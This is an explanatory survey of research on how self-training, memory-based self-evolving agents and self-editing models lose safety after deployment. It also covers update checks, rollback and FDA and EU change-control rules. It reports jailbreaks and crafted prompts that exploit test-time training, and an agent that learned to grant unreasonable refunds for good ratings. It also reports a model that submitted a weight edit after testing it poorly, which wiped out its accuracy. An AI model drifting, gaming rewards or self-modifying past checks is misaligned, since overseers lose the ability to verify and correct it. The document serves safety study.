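Training on an objective without a safety term can make a model more or less safe. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied which happens when a model trains on the majority vote among its own answers. For every 100 competition mathematics questions, they included 60 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This is unlabeled adaptation because the models updated their weights using incoming prompts without correct answers.

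The five models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the jailbreaks came from three public collections. Attack success is the percentage of held-out jailbreaks from the same collection that produced a harmful response. The last three columns give mathematics accuracy in percent.

| Model | Jailbreak collection | Attack success, before → after | Before training | After mathematics only | After mixed stream |
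|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | WildJailbreak | 36 → 2 | 24.0 | 37.7 | 32.3 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama artifacts | 82 → 94 | 24.0 | 37.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Llama artifacts | 74 → 0 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Llama artifacts | 90 → 88 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, 3 billion | JailbreakV-28k | 5 → 1 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that voting strengthens whichever response is already dominant. The first two rows fit this well, but the third does not, because a model that at first complied with 74% of the jailbreaks learned to refuse them all. Attack success fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection and rose in one.

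The exceptions may be due to how the program counted votes, which was to take the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, whereas harmful responses end in many different ways. If 45 of 64 responses comply but all end differently, and the other 19 refuse with the same ending, refusal wins the vote. Much of the gain in safety may therefore come from this counting method, and a different one could change the result.

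Every mixed run produced lower mathematics accuracy than training on mathematics alone, although the mixed runs were longer to make up for the added prompts. The Qwen models still improved on their starting accuracy, but several Llama models ended below theirs. The smallest Llama model often called a question "a classic problem" and answered 0.

Training on mathematics alone had little effect on safety. Attack success changed by at most six percentage points in 14 of 15 tests, and in the other it fell from 35% to 5%. Safety worsened when other prompts were mixed in. Adding 50 harmless instructions instead of jailbreaks still raised attack success in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions also makes it more willing to follow harmful ones. This result matters more for ordinary products than the jailbreak results do,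 because it requires no attacker.

Prompts crafted to exploit the training did more damage, raising attack success against the largest Llama model from about 1% to 45% and reducing its mathematics accuracy to 3.3%. A simple filter that withheld the reward whenever the winning answer was not a number prevented the side effects of ordinary jailbreaks in the smallest Qwen model, but it did not stop the crafted prompts.

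None of these runs included a penalty for moving away from the original model, so they show what can happen without that safeguard but not how much it would help.

### Losing refusals without seeing a harmful request

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves and found that all of them had become less safe. In one method, the model sets itself coding problems and solves them. This needs no human labels, but running the code provides feedback, so it differs from the earlier methods, which adapt to unlabeled target data. The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, checked their safety every ten steps, and found a steady decline.

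The self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so removing harmful examples would not have prevented the decline. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

A language-model agent, which carries out tasks with tools and often keeps notes for later use, can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder work through software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it found. Before those rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. With the stored strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Repeating the safety test on the model without its memory would have shown no change, so a test has to cover everything that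 can change, including stored notes and tools.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect when the stored experience came only from harmless tasks. Attack success rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On one set of harmful web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

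Longer prompts can weaken a model's safety by themselves, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 38% of the time with the extra instructions and 51% with the memories, so the content of the memories was responsible for the difference. Most memories describe how to complete a task and give no examples of when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused more harmless requests.

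Changes in memory can also take effect suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. The agent remained stable until round 50, and the test at that point gave no warning that its safety would collapse by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which led it to associate refunds with good ratings.

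### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights. The model also received graded answers to practice math problems and tools for running itself and examining its internal states. It then wrote code that changed selected weights without gradient training. Grading requires knowing the correct answers, so this adaptation relied on labels.

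A short edit can change a model's behavior considerably. The best edit from the first eight sessions added 0.5 to one kind of parameter throughout the network, which raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Fewer answers ran past the length limit after the edit.

In these sessions, a program tested each edit once on problems the model could not access, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, had no such check and submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not show a loss of accuracy.

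The same gap can affect safety, because a check that contains only mathematics problems cannot show whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. Fan and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate every self-edited model for safety as well as task performance, and that a person approve it before use.

### Checking updates and undoing them

Checking each update before keeping it can miss a gradual decline if the check compares the model only with its previous version. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate by no more than two percentage points. If each update lowers it by one point, all of them pass, and after 30 updates the rate has fallen by 30 points. If the developer instead compared each version with a frozen copy of the model that passed the original test, they would reject the third update because the total drop would be three points.

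A method that updates after every batch leaves little time for such checks. A developer can instead let the approved model answer users while a copy learns in the background, and switch to the copy only when it passes. This gives up immediate adaptation, the main attraction of test-time methods, but users only receive answers from a tested model.

Choosing which updates to keep is also difficult. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn trading skills while their weights stay fixed. They froze each agent's stored memories and skills after every update and tested the same ability again. The agents could generate updates that substantially improved performance on new tasks, but the updates they kept consistently helped less. These results concern trading, but a developer who screens updates for safety also has to tell good ones from bad ones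 with a limited test.

Other safeguards restrict how an agent uses what it has learned. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision each time. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

If a bad update gets through, the developer needs a way to undo it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that weight changes are harder to reverse than changes to stored text. Restoring a saved copy brings back the exact earlier weights, but removing one update while keeping the later ones is difficult. If update 300 of 1,000 was harmful, the developer can return to update 299 but loses the 700 updates that followed. Replaying them requires a log of the inputs, which may contain private data, and the results may differ because each update depended on the weights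 before it.

Text can be hard to clean up too, because an agent may have copied a bad note into other notes or built a tool from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found that researchers have concentrated on blocking and containing bad changes. There is little evidence on whether a repaired agent stays repaired once it starts learning again.

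### Rules for systems that keep learning

Chen and colleagues note that the parameters of deployed language models typically stay fixed. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that medical devices using AI were also "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. The experiments with stored memories are therefore closer to current practice than those that change the weights.

Regulators nevertheless provide for devices that change. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether medical devices may be sold. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025 version), describes how a manufacturer can get changes approved in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. According to StarFish Medical, a device design company, the guidance also covers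 models that update automatically.

FDA officials explained the procedure in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), which covered the previous version of the guidance. The plan is optional. If a change appears in an approved plan, follows the plan's methods and meets its performance criteria, the manufacturer documents the change and needs no new submission. Any other change may require one.

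The manufacturer of a tumor classifier that adapts to a new hospital would have trouble showing that it meets the performance criteria. The manufacturer can state in advance that only the normalization statistics will change, but cannot measure the resulting accuracy without labels from that hospital. One solution would be to label a small sample at each site.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. As adopted in 2024, it requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change is not substantial if the provider planned it in advance and documented it in the first assessment. The Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a feedback loop much like the one in self-training.

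These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products.

Both sets of rules depend on the manufacturer describing changes before they happen. This is practical for re-estimating means and variances, because the manufacturer knows which numbers will change and how the device will compute them. It is much harder with a model like Fan and colleagues', which chose its own edits after examining its failures.
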